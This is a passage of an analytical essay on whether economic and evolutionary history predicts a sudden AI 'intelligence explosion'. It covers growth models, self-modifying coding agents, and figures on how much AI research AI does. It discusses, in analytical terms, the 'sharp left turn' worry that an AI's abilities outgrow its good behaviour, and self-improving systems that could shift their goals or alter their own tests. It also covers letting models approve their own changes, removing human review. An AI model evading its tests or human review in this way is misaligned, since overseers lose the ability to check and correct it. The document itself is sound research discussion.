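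Roodman's own test counts against a completely smooth curve. For each date, he fitted the model only to the earlier data and checked where the next figure fell in the model's forecast. World product in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The figures since 1990 were all low. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, as one would expect from Hanson's modes.

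*Historical economic growth trends*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, also found that growth fell well behind the hyperbolic trend during the twentieth century. It notes that slower population growth might be the cause, since birth rates fall in rich countries. The predicted date of the explosion also depends heavily on the period used to calculate it. Extrapolating from growth between AD 500 and 1000 gives a date of about 2100, while extrapolating from growth between 1300 and 1950 gives the late twentieth century.

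Even the recent, best-documented growth mode may not be exponential in the way Hanson assumes. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that productivity grows by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages, across many countries and periods.

### How little the early figures can decide

The choice between a smooth curve and separate modes depends mostly on growth before 1500, for which the evidence is very poor. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Roodman adds that each author has tended to copy or adjust earlier estimates. The broad agreement among published estimates is therefore only weak evidence that they are accurate.

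Hanson's hunting mode rests on only two population estimates before 10,000 BC. One comes from the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss, who put the population at half a million. Roodman found that Weiss's own figures for density and inhabited area, 0.28 people per square kilometre over 34.5 million square kilometres, give 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily supposed that the paper contained an error. Hanson had adopted Weiss's figure to replace older guesses by the ecologist Edward Deevey. Deevey's numbers imply a doubling time of about 206,000 years, close to Hanson's 224,000, but both are based on guesses, so their agreement doesn't confirm the rate.

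Garfinkel argues that a single jump around the Industrial Revolution fits the record at least as well as hyperbolic growth. When he fitted the growth equation to the population figures up to 1700, he got an exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5, which does not rule out plain exponential growth.

In a debate about the paper, the AI researcher Paul Christiano showed that the evidence for an early acceleration depends heavily on the estimated size of the world economy in year 0. If the economy grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it 13,000-fold. That would leave only about 15,000 people on Earth in 10,000 BC, so growth must have sped up well before industry. But if the estimate for year 0 is too low, and the economy only doubled over the next 1,500 years, the same rate would imply a believable 100-fold increase over the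 earlier 10,000 years, and the evidence for an early acceleration disappears. Christiano accepts that the error could easily be this large.

He still prefers continuous acceleration. A series of three exponentials has many more adjustable numbers than one noisy hyperbolic curve, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He also found that random histories generated by a continuous model often look like separate exponentials joined together. Garfinkel replies that foragers, farmers and industrial societies differ in ways that matter for growth. For example, foragers who moved constantly could hardly build up capital, and farming societies had to get nearly all their energy from plants and animals. Garfinkel considers the two descriptions about equally plausible.

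In a blog post, Hanson claims support from archaeological evidence that modern behaviour developed gradually in Africa, because his model implies a smooth acceleration between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago. A hyperbolic curve would also produce gradual change, so the evidence counts against a sudden revolution but does not favour his model over the hyperbolic one.

### Milestones that accelerate by construction

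The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a broader case for acceleration, covering both life and technology. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plots milestones such as the first cells, the first mammals, writing and the computer. The chart shows the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago it happened, with both scales logarithmic. The points lie near a straight line running from billions of years down to a few years, which Kurzweil presents as one accelerating process. Critics such as the biologist PZ Myers accused him of choosing events that suited his argument. Kurzweil defends himself with a chart that combines 15 lists compiled by other people.

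Using other people's lists does not remove the problem if they all remember the past in the same way. Suppose someone lists one event for each threefold step towards the present, at 3 billion years ago, 1 billion, 333 million and so on. If an event happened T years ago, the next one happened T/3 years ago, so

gap = T − T/3 = (2/3)T

The gap is always proportional to the event's age. On Kurzweil's axes this gives a perfectly straight line, whatever actually happened.

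The same thing happens if the true pace of events never changes. Suppose one important event occurs every century, and historians remember every event from the last century, one in ten from around 1,000 years ago and one in a thousand from around 100,000 years ago. That leaves about 2.3 remembered events for each tenfold step back in time, so events on the chart appear to accelerate dramatically. This acceleration comes entirely from forgetting, much as the length of the interval can produce an apparent acceleration in measured rates of change.

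Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, pointed out in 2006 that a chart of this kind always shows the gaps shrinking to nothing at the date when someone draws it. Someone who drew one in 1500 would have found a singularity in 1500. If the gaps were shrinking towards 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity, they would be proportional to the time left until then. With the threefold spacing above, a milestone in 2015 would be followed by another 20 years later, and the chart would flatten out near the present instead of continuing down in a straight line.

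Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had gathered many of the lists that Kurzweil used, came to the opposite conclusion. He fitted his milestones with a logistic curve, which climbs ever faster at first and then levels off, and argued that the pace of change was near its peak. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006) he objected that natural growth eventually follows such a curve. The early part of a logistic curve is almost identical to an exponential, so the same milestones can support both forecasts.

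World product and population are better evidence in this respect, because researchers can try to estimate them for any date, whether or not anything memorable happened then.

### Hard steps and survivors

The history of life has another bias, which would remain even if the list of events were complete. Only a planet where evolution produced observers has anyone to study its fossils. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had taken a large fraction of the Sun's lifetime to appear. The time evolution needs has no obvious connection to a star's lifetime. If evolution typically needed far less time, intelligent life should have appeared early. Carter inferred that it typically needs far more, so most planets never produce intelligent life and the Earth was very lucky.

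He supposed that intelligent life requires several improbable steps in a fixed order. Let step i have a chance λᵢ of happening in any given year once the steps before it are complete, and let the planet stay habitable for T years. If every step is hard, so that each λᵢT is far below one, the probability density for the steps happening at times t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ is close to

λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ

The times of the steps do not appear in this expression, so among the rare planets that complete every step, all sequences of times in the right order are equally likely, and the difficulty of each step cancels out. The average gap between steps is T/(n + 1), which is also the average time left after the last step.

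On planets lucky enough to complete every step in time, a step that would normally take 100 billion years takes as long, on average, as one that would normally take 10 trillion. Yudkowsky's lockpicker example is a case of this. If the Earth is habitable for about 5.5 billion years, of which about one billion remain, the formula gives an estimate of four or five hard steps. The estimate is rough because individual gaps can vary a great deal.

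Suppose sex, as a change of optimizer, made every later evolutionary step ten times more likely in any given year, but those steps were still very improbable. On the planets that produced observers, the average gap between steps would be the same after sex as before it. The long wait between the first sexual organisms and large animals would then provide almost no evidence of how much sex sped up evolution.

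Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Anders Sandberg and colleagues applied this reasoning to the dates of several transitions, in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021). They began with very broad assumptions about how hard each step might be, updated them on the dates, and estimated expected waiting times longer than the lifetime of the Earth, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. They say the opposite conclusion would require much earlier dates, evidence that a transition happened more than once, very conservative starting assumptions, or another explanation for the long delays.

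Daniel Mills and colleagues offered another explanation in *Science Advances* in 2025, developing the environmental argument described earlier, in which each advance followed fairly quickly once conditions allowed it. They also questioned whether the supposedly hard steps were unique. Complex cells might have arisen several times, with all but one line dying out, or the first success might have occupied the available habitats and kept out later ones. If so, a step's appearing only once in the record is weak evidence that it was improbable.

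Both sides rely on a handful of dates from one planet, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' result depends partly on their starting assumptions.

Selection of this kind is a smaller problem for farming, which began independently in several parts of the world and so is unlikely to have begun by extraordinary luck.

### What a law would need

A law linking changes of optimizer to faster growth would need a rule for identifying both, and researchers would have to settle the rule before looking at the dates. AI Impacts did this for accelerations. Its rule counts an acceleration as fast if the world economy doubled in some number of years and had never before doubled within four times that long. Its researchers then checked a series of estimates of world product and found two apparent cases. In one, output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled within 4,000 years. The figures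 are doubtful, like all figures for that period, but the rule could have turned up an acceleration nobody had thought of, or none at all. Researchers would likewise have to decide whether DNA, printing or networks of engineers count as changes of optimizer without knowing how fast growth was afterwards.

The law would also need independent cases. Industry began in one region and spread from there, so Britain, Germany and Japan do not count as three tests. Farming and writing are more promising; people invented writing separately in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica. Garfinkel cites studies of radiocarbon dates in which regional populations surged when intensive farming began. But Christiano suspected that the researchers had placed the start of intensive farming wherever the population began to rise, and Garfinkel was unsure whether they had. If they did, the match is not evidence for the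 law, just as a burst of new artifacts cannot be used both to date the arrival of modern minds and to confirm its effects.

The most neglected requirement is a count of failures. Hanson observes that parts of the economy often grow much faster than the whole, but almost always slow as the size of the whole economy begins to limit them. We can't estimate the odds that the next one will transform the economy by studying only the two or three that did. Some changes of optimizer also fail. Half of Lenski's bacterial populations evolved much higher mutation rates, yet they improved only slightly faster than the rest.

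Three successes out of three would not show much even if researchers had met every other condition. If such changes worked only 37% of the time, three in a row would succeed about one time in twenty. Researchers would need 29 successes without a failure to show with the same confidence that such changes work at least nine times in ten. A laboratory could run that many pairs of sexual and asexual yeast populations, but human history contains only one independent industrial revolution.

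## What a change of optimizer would mean in today's AI

Researchers can rerun a self-modifying program as often as their budgets allow, which nobody can do with the Industrial Revolution. Several groups have run such programs repeatedly since 2025, and the leading AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Whether any of this is a change of optimizer depends on which part of an AI system changed.

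### The levels of an AI system

Most leading AI systems are built around a large language model, a program that produces text and computer code. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of adjustable numbers. A training algorithm sets the weights by running the model on examples or tasks and repeatedly making small changes to them to improve the results. Developers surround the model with a scaffold, ordinary software that supplies instructions, tools, a memory and rules for what to do next. A model with a scaffold that lets it carry out long tasks is called an agent.

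| Level | What changes it today | Nearest counterpart in life or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and programs | The model, at each request | A steam engine |
| Scaffold | Developers and some agents | Writing and methods of thinking |
| Weights | The training algorithm | The brain |
| Training algorithm, architecture and data | Researchers, with help from models | The cycle of mutation, recombination and selection |
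| Aims, tests and decisions about what to keep | Mostly researchers | What the environment rewards |
| Chips | Engineers and investors | Land, energy and population |

Like the brain, a model's weights are the product of one optimizer and are themselves an optimizer. In most systems the weights stay the same during use, so whatever a model works out in one session is lost unless the scaffold saves it. A model without a memory is therefore like the cat in Yudkowsky's example, which learns over its lifetime but loses what it learned when it dies.

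A change comparable to the evolution of sex would alter how training generates, combines or tests variants. The closest match would be a reliable way to merge what two separately trained models had learned. A change comparable to language would preserve a session's results and make them available to other copies of the model. Scaffolds with shared memory already do some of this.

Researchers have been improving the training level for years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by 2026 better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 times a year. People made most of those improvements, so the human researcher was the protected level. Self-redesign in Yudkowsky's sense would require a model's own work to change the methods that produce its successor,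 without people deciding at each step which changes to keep.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, works on the lowest level of the table. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores candidate programs automatically. A language model then writes altered versions of programs from a database. The system compiles and scores these versions and adds only the best correct ones to the database, as starting points for the next round. To keep the database from filling up with near-copies, the system can maintain separate "islands" of programs or reserve room for programs of different length and complexity.

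*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the language model to a source of mutations and the evaluator to a fitness function. The comparison is fair, except that the mutations are far from blind, because a model trained on a great deal of code tends to propose changes that have some chance of working.

The model, the search procedure and the evaluator all stayed fixed during a search. Choosing the evaluator was often the hard part. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), subject-matter experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

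*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit designs and the small routines that multiply matrices among the things the system has improved. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in training. Google DeepMind reported that one of these routines became 23% faster, which cut the training time of Gemini, the model family AlphaEvolve uses, by 1%. A program from the bottom of the table had therefore improved the process that produces the weights, which is the connection Yudkowsky had in mind.

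Gains like this one are unlikely to compound for long. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, a routine that already uses its chip at 50% efficiency can only double in speed. Other problems also have a best possible answer, and repeated searches will converge on it. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source successor, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, so others can reproduce the method. This doesn't show that the method's results build on one another.

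### Agents that rewrite their own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change would help. Such proofs are very hard to find, and nobody built a practical version. The self-modifying agents of the past two years test each change instead of proving that it would help.

Today's self-improving AI systems mostly change their scaffolds. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a scaffold is ordinary code, which a coding agent can edit directly. Nobody knows how to improve a model by editing its billions of weights one at a time, so changing them requires a training algorithm, which is slow and expensive to run.

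The best-known of these agents is the *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025). It keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round it selects some as parents, and each parent modifies its own code to produce a new agent. The system tests the new agents on programming problems, adds those that still work to the archive, and discards the rest. Keeping many lineages lets a mediocre agent become the ancestor of a good one.

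After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real programming problems, compared with 20% for the first. The improvements included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a step that produced several solutions and chose among them. Later agents inherited these improvements, but the model's weights (the "brain") stayed fixed, and the agents could not alter the rules of selection, including how the archive worked and how the system chose parents. This is closer to cumulative culture than to self-redesign.

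Coding skill should help an agent modify its own code, so the gains could in principle compound. There is some evidence that they did, since a version in which the original agent did all the modifying improved less. But according to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), the designers of a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, observed that an agent's test score does not always match its potential for further self-improvement. Their system therefore decides which lineages to extend by estimating how well an agent's descendants will do.

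A program with a record of its family tree can at least estimate how much a change will help many generations later, which natural selection cannot do. This is a real but small change of optimizer. The Mendel Gödel Machine instead improves the diagnosis behind each modification without needing more test runs, so the same number of runs should achieve more. In both cases, people redesigned the search, and the agents worked within it.

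*Hyperagents* (2026) describes a system that combines an agent that does the task with a second agent that improves the first, and the second agent's own procedure can also be edited. The system improved over time at coding, reviewing papers, designing rewards for robots and grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. It also outperformed the Darwin Gödel Machine and versions of itself without self-improvement. Of the systems described here, it comes closest to changing its own optimizer, though it changes only the scaffold and is still tested in ways that people chose.

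It is less clear whether its gains compound. *Hyperagents* claims only that the design "can potentially support self-accelerating progress". Rising scores don't show that each round made the next more productive. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) identifies the main difficulty as checking that a modification improves later rounds without shifting the system's goal or damaging its existing abilities. The safeguards it recommends include testing on held-out problems and being able to return to an earlier version. A system that can rewrite more of itself has a greater need for a fixed test that it can't alter.

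### How much AI research AI now does

At the large companies, people are still involved in using one model to build the next. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how far its model Claude has taken over the company's AI research and development. The index uses a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work reached at least the next level down, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. None of the work was fully autonomous, which would mean finding a problem, solving it and deploying the solution with no human involvement, as Mint's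 *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains.

Anthropic's own model made these ratings. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. The result measures who does the work, so a company could hand a quarter of its research to Claude without working any faster.

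OpenAI published comparable figures the same month in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. But people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a tiny share of what the agents produced, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reasonably reads the 3.1 figure as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace.

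The most direct evidence on speed comes from METR, an independent organisation that measures AI abilities. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reported on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the amount of computation used in training) had not caused the speed-up, and attributed most of it to AI.

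This conflicts less than it appears to with Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report from September, which found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI. If AI caused between half and all of the extra 0.9, it raised the pace by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.9, which is less than a doubling. METR also had data on internal models that finished training as late as October, after the system card was published.

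Staff who used the best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR had already noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that such self-reports are unreliable. Even if the staff were right, the gap between 12 and 1.9 suggests that much of each person's gain did not make the next model arrive sooner. Benchmark scores have limits too, because a company can improve faster at what benchmarks test than at everything else.

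Outsiders cannot fully check the result. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that Anthropic had redacted a lot, including exactly what was driving the speed-up. Knowing what drove it would be the best way to tell whether the optimizer had changed.

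### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, because people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean several different things. Their model extends the equation for research productivity that economists use for human science by letting better AI add to research effort. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

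r × e × c > 1

The three quantities are:

- **r**, the return to research, or how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both tripled each year, so r is about 1.
- **e**, the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.
- **c**, the number of points gained when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient, which is about 6.5.

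The threshold for e is therefore 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. There is almost no direct evidence on e, so the economists made a rough estimate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no proven benefit. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that is 9% per point, well below the threshold. The estimate combines figures from two models, because the staff were describing Claude Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

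With e at 0.09, the product of the three numbers is about 0.6. If AlphaEvolve makes training 1% more efficient, the resulting better models eventually add a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on towards a total of 2.5%. Yudkowsky's self-improving compiler stalled at 25% for the same reason. Even so, with feedback of this strength, growth in staff and chips produces about two and a half times as much progress as it would otherwise. A company's progress could therefore become twice as fast while the feedback remained too weak to sustain itself, which would fit METR's findings.

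The feedback is probably getting stronger. The 12-fold figure in METR's report is twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. At 15% per point, productivity doubles in five points, so if the newer model was less than five points better, the self-reports would put Anthropic past the threshold if taken at face value. They shouldn't be, because when experiments also need computing power, research effort rises by less than the staff's own speed-up. Even so, they show that the estimate would not have to change much to cross the threshold.

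Even feedback above the threshold might not last. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, overall efficiency would only double, and further progress would depend on improving the other. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares agents to robots that have so far picked the low-hanging fruit.

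Chips could also hold progress back. Studies of past training runs suggest that algorithmic improvements have helped more at large scale than at small scale. In an extreme version of this, which Cunningham and colleagues work through, better algorithms stop helping altogether unless training compute grows as well. A part of a self-redesigning AI that stays fixed can therefore limit the pace, although Yudkowsky argued that such parts would matter little because they would do no optimizing.

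Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), call their estimates very loose and a first draft. They find none of the reasons for a slowdown overwhelming and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In the November report, METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic.

### More labour or a new optimizer

Most of what the companies have measured is more labour for the same optimizer. OpenAI's agents write code, run experiments and fix faults, much as extra staff would, while people choose the problems and judge the results. Farming similarly fed more people who thought in the old way. The comparison fails in one respect, because each generation of agents is better partly thanks to the work of the one before, whereas harvests did not improve the next generation's brains in that way.

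Whether this becomes a change of optimizer depends mainly on who decides what to keep. There are early signs of a shift toward AI. In a comparison from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But according to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

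The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the slowest step at Anthropic is now people reviewing the code that Claude writes. Adding more agents to write code would do little to speed up this step. Letting models approve the changes would speed it up, but it would also change the optimizer, because review decides which improvements are kept.

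## Whether past transitions are evidence about self-redesigning AI

Experiments on self-modifying programs are direct evidence about AI, while the history of cells, sex, language and industry is indirect evidence that counts only if AI shares whatever made those changes matter. Most of the argument concerns the rise of humans, the one case in which a new kind of mind appeared and outpaced the evolution that produced it.

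### The case for expecting another jump

In November 2008, during his dispute with Hanson, Yudkowsky published a dialogue called *Surprised by Brains*. Its two characters have watched the universe up to the first humans but have never seen an intelligence, and they argue about what creatures with language might do. The Skeptic reasons sensibly from all the evidence he has but turns out to be wrong. He argues that optimization is slow, since every known example took millions of years, and that the hominids' handaxes look crude beside anything natural selection has made. The Believer answers that brains have only just begun to build on earlier results, and that they can rule out whole classes of bad designs without trying each one.

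A reader asked whether the parable was itself a surface analogy, which was Yudkowsky's complaint about Hanson's growth modes. Yudkowsky agreed that it was, and said that if it proved anything, the debate would already be over. He only wanted to counter the feeling that such a jump is too absurd to consider. He added that he chose his analogies using knowledge they did not contain, so a reader who doubts that knowledge gets little from the parable.

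Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, made a stronger claim in 2022. He predicted that at some point an AI's abilities would start to generalize far beyond its training, so that it mastered fields such as physics and bioengineering, a change that became known as the "sharp left turn". He drew on human evolution, in which natural selection shaped brains for foraging and social life, and those brains later built rockets. Soares was mainly worried about safety, because he expected an AI's good behaviour to generalize less well than its abilities, but his argument also implies a sudden change of pace.

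*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) retells the parable as a game among gods who each sponsor a kind of organism. Two million years ago, the god of the hominids announces that it has nearly won. The other gods object that hominids have no claws, armour or poison, and that whales have bigger brains. The book also describes advantages a machine would have over any brain, such as transistors that switch far faster than neurons and software that is easy to copy. These facts about computers support the forecast much more than the parable does.

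### A possible jump and a likely one

The human case does show that a large jump is possible. Anyone who holds that optimization must always be as slow as natural selection has to explain the steam engine. Whether a jump is likely is a separate matter, which can be put in terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × P(human jump, if AI will jump) ÷ P(human jump, if AI will not)

Suppose someone gives a sudden AI jump a 10% chance before thinking about human history. If the human jump was twice as probable in a world where AI will also jump as in one where it won't, the chance rises to 18%. If it was ten times as probable, the chance rises to 53%. If it was equally probable in both, perhaps because it had a special cause that AI lacks, the chance stays at 10%. Christiano and Pope, discussed below, argue that it was about equally probable in both.

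The human example is also, at best, evidence about relative speed, not about whether a change could happen in weeks or months. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, quotes Yudkowsky's definition of "fast" as weeks or hours, not years or decades. Even on the quickest reading of the archaeological record, human culture took tens of thousands of years to take off.

Hanson also reasons from the past, but he assumes less. In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, he calls his growth forecast unconditional, meaning that it covers the next big innovation, whatever that turns out to be. The forecast therefore doesn't require AI to share a mechanism with farming or industry. But it applies to AI only if AI is the next big innovation, which he did not claim.

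### Whether an AI would know what to change

Hanson's main objection to Yudkowsky's forecast is that an AI able to rewrite its own optimizer need not have "anything like the wisdom to usefully make such changes". If he is right, gaining that ability might not be among the most dramatic transitions. Similarly, people can already edit human genes, including genes active in the brain, but nobody knows which edits would make a person think much better.

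The natural reply is that an AI better than people at AI research would have this wisdom by definition, since research skill is largely knowing which changes will help. Unlike most claims in this dispute, this one can be tested. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) cites studies in which AI systems found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety, and in some situations predicted more accurately which research ideas would work. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks, drawn from the company's own research, that experienced staff can complete in hours or days.

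The reply is good, but it changes the argument. The jump now depends on research skill, and access to one's own code matters only because the skill is applied there. Nothing in the history of cells or sex involves research skill, so those cases are no longer precedents. Language and science still are, but people used language for thousands of years and science for centuries without redesigning a brain.

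### What natural selection rewarded

Christiano made the best-known objection to the human analogy in a 2018 blog post on how quickly AI would transform the economy. According to the analogy, human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains, yet humans are incomparably better at technology, so a modest improvement to an AI might also have enormous effects. Christiano replied that natural selection was hardly rewarding technological ability in the ancestors of chimpanzees. What helps a chimpanzee survive overlaps little with what helps a species do science, so simple changes that would greatly improve scientific ability could go unused for millions of years.

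He argued that a process changes smoothly on the measure it is optimizing but can change abruptly on others. Humans are better than chimpanzees at the things chimpanzees need to do, but by a much smaller margin than at other things. AI developers, unlike evolution, are trying to make their systems useful, so he expected usefulness to improve fairly continuously.

One could object that natural selection always optimizes reproductive success, and that humans did make a jump by that measure, from a few thousand breeding individuals to billions. Christiano's answer was that selection cannot look ahead, and that it acts on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge that will make their descendants dominant. This fits Yudkowsky's own explanation of why changes of optimizer were so rare.

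A second, stronger objection is that developers do not train models directly on usefulness. They train them to predict text and then to earn high scores on tasks, and abilities that nobody aimed at sometimes appear. But a company that notices a valuable ability in its models will start to optimize for it within months, rather than millions of years. Companies already do this with AI research. Chan and colleagues describe the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady, which is roughly what we would expect from Christiano's argument. We don't yet know whether progress will stay steady if AI does most of the research.

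Christiano's argument is about sudden jumps, and it is compatible with very fast growth that arrives in stages. He expected AI to speed up economic growth enormously, with slower doublings of output before the fastest ones.

### Learning that used to be lost

Christiano's objection concerns the target of selection, while Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, focuses on where learning took place and whether it was kept. Before culture, nearly everything learned was lost at death, so only slow genetic changes accumulated. Culture allowed the faster learning within lifetimes to accumulate too.

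Pope roughly estimates how much faster culture advances than genes. If a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion per generation, while evolution makes one. Even if culture keeps only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times faster. The estimate assumes that one brain update is worth at least one generation of selection, which nobody has measured. Perreault found that artifacts change only about six times faster than animals, though this was a comparison of their sizes, not of knowledge. The exact number matters little to Pope's argument, which requires only that culture suddenly reduced a very large waste.

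He then argues that AI developers avoid this waste. They tune the method on smaller models and then train one large model, so they don't use billions of times more computation on learners they later delete than on the process that designs them. OpenAI could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. Pope concedes that developers train each new model from scratch, but each one uses so much more computation than the last that perfectly reusing earlier training would gain them comparatively little. He says that once we know why the human jump happened, and that AI lacks that cause, evolution should play no part in our forecasts, even as an illustration.

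Pope is claiming that the ratio in the odds formula is exactly one, which is too strong. Yudkowsky had already given a reason to doubt it in Ngo and Yudkowsky, a written discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He suggests that systems often contain thresholds as well as smooth trends, and that people imagine one smooth curve only because they don't know where the thresholds are. Humanity crossed one, connected with communication or culture. He thinks it would be a mistake to assume that nothing similar could happen elsewhere. If the human case is a sample of how complicated learning systems behave, it should shift our expectations a little even for systems where that particular cause is absent.

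AI may also waste some of what it learns, because models by default lose what they work out in a session. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. At that rate, it would take about two days to generate as much text as Meta used to train its 2024 model Llama 3, about 15 trillion tokens. Most of this output repeats what the model already knows, and companies can train later models on the useful part, so the loss is much smaller than the one Pope attributes to animals. It is still larger than he allowed for in 2023, before companies ran agents on this scale.

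Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible by other routes. AIs could contribute to AI research, with progress speeding up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do, or they could seek out new training data that gave them useful abilities. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the human transition, because neither would suddenly release an optimizer many orders of magnitude faster than any before it. He also expects either to be easier to manage, because researchers can already experiment on both processes. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mostly about what justifies the forecast and how sudden the change would be.

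### Starting from human culture

If humans pulled ahead of other apes mainly by accumulating culture, AI may already have received most of that benefit, because a language model learns from a large share of what people have written over thousands of years. Further progress would then depend on adding new knowledge, which is slow for people too.

This inheritance appears to be running out. According to Chan and colleagues, internet data is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress, and people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for systems that are better than they are. Developers increasingly have models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer quickly, but in biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment.

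Those who expect an acceleration reply that AIs can copy one another exactly and almost instantly, while a person needs twenty years of schooling to absorb a fraction of what earlier generations knew. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper, says that copying could add the equivalent of millions of people to the thousands who now work on the most advanced AI. Chan and colleagues get this figure by dividing 10 trillion tokens a day by the roughly 500,000 that a model uses on a task that takes a person one workday. The result is about 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. They assume that AI systems as good as top researchers would cost no more to run than today's systems.

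Copying solves only half the problem, because in Henrich's model perfect copying also removes the variation that lets a skill improve. Copies of one AI model share the same weights, and so presumably many of the same blind spots. They can still explore different ideas, but may differ from one another much less than a million people would.

Early evidence on agents working in parallel fits this concern. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents mainly lets them finish more problems sooner, while the gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly and may stop. He admits that there is little experimental data, and he extrapolates very far, from about a hundred agents to a billion. However, many people credit a large group of agents with OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.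 If they are right, such groups can sometimes do more than finish easy work faster.

Exact copying also affects who benefits from an improvement. In the discussion that followed *Surprised by Brains*, Hanson noted that early humans kept their lead over chimpanzees partly because useful genes rarely cross between species. Human inventions spread by imitation, which limits the lead of whoever has them first. Yudkowsky accepted that improvements might spread among AIs, but replied that a person could not install a better algorithm in their own brain. His reply is a persuasive argument that humans would fall behind AIs, but a much weaker argument that one AI would outrun the others.

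### Foresight, delays and hardware

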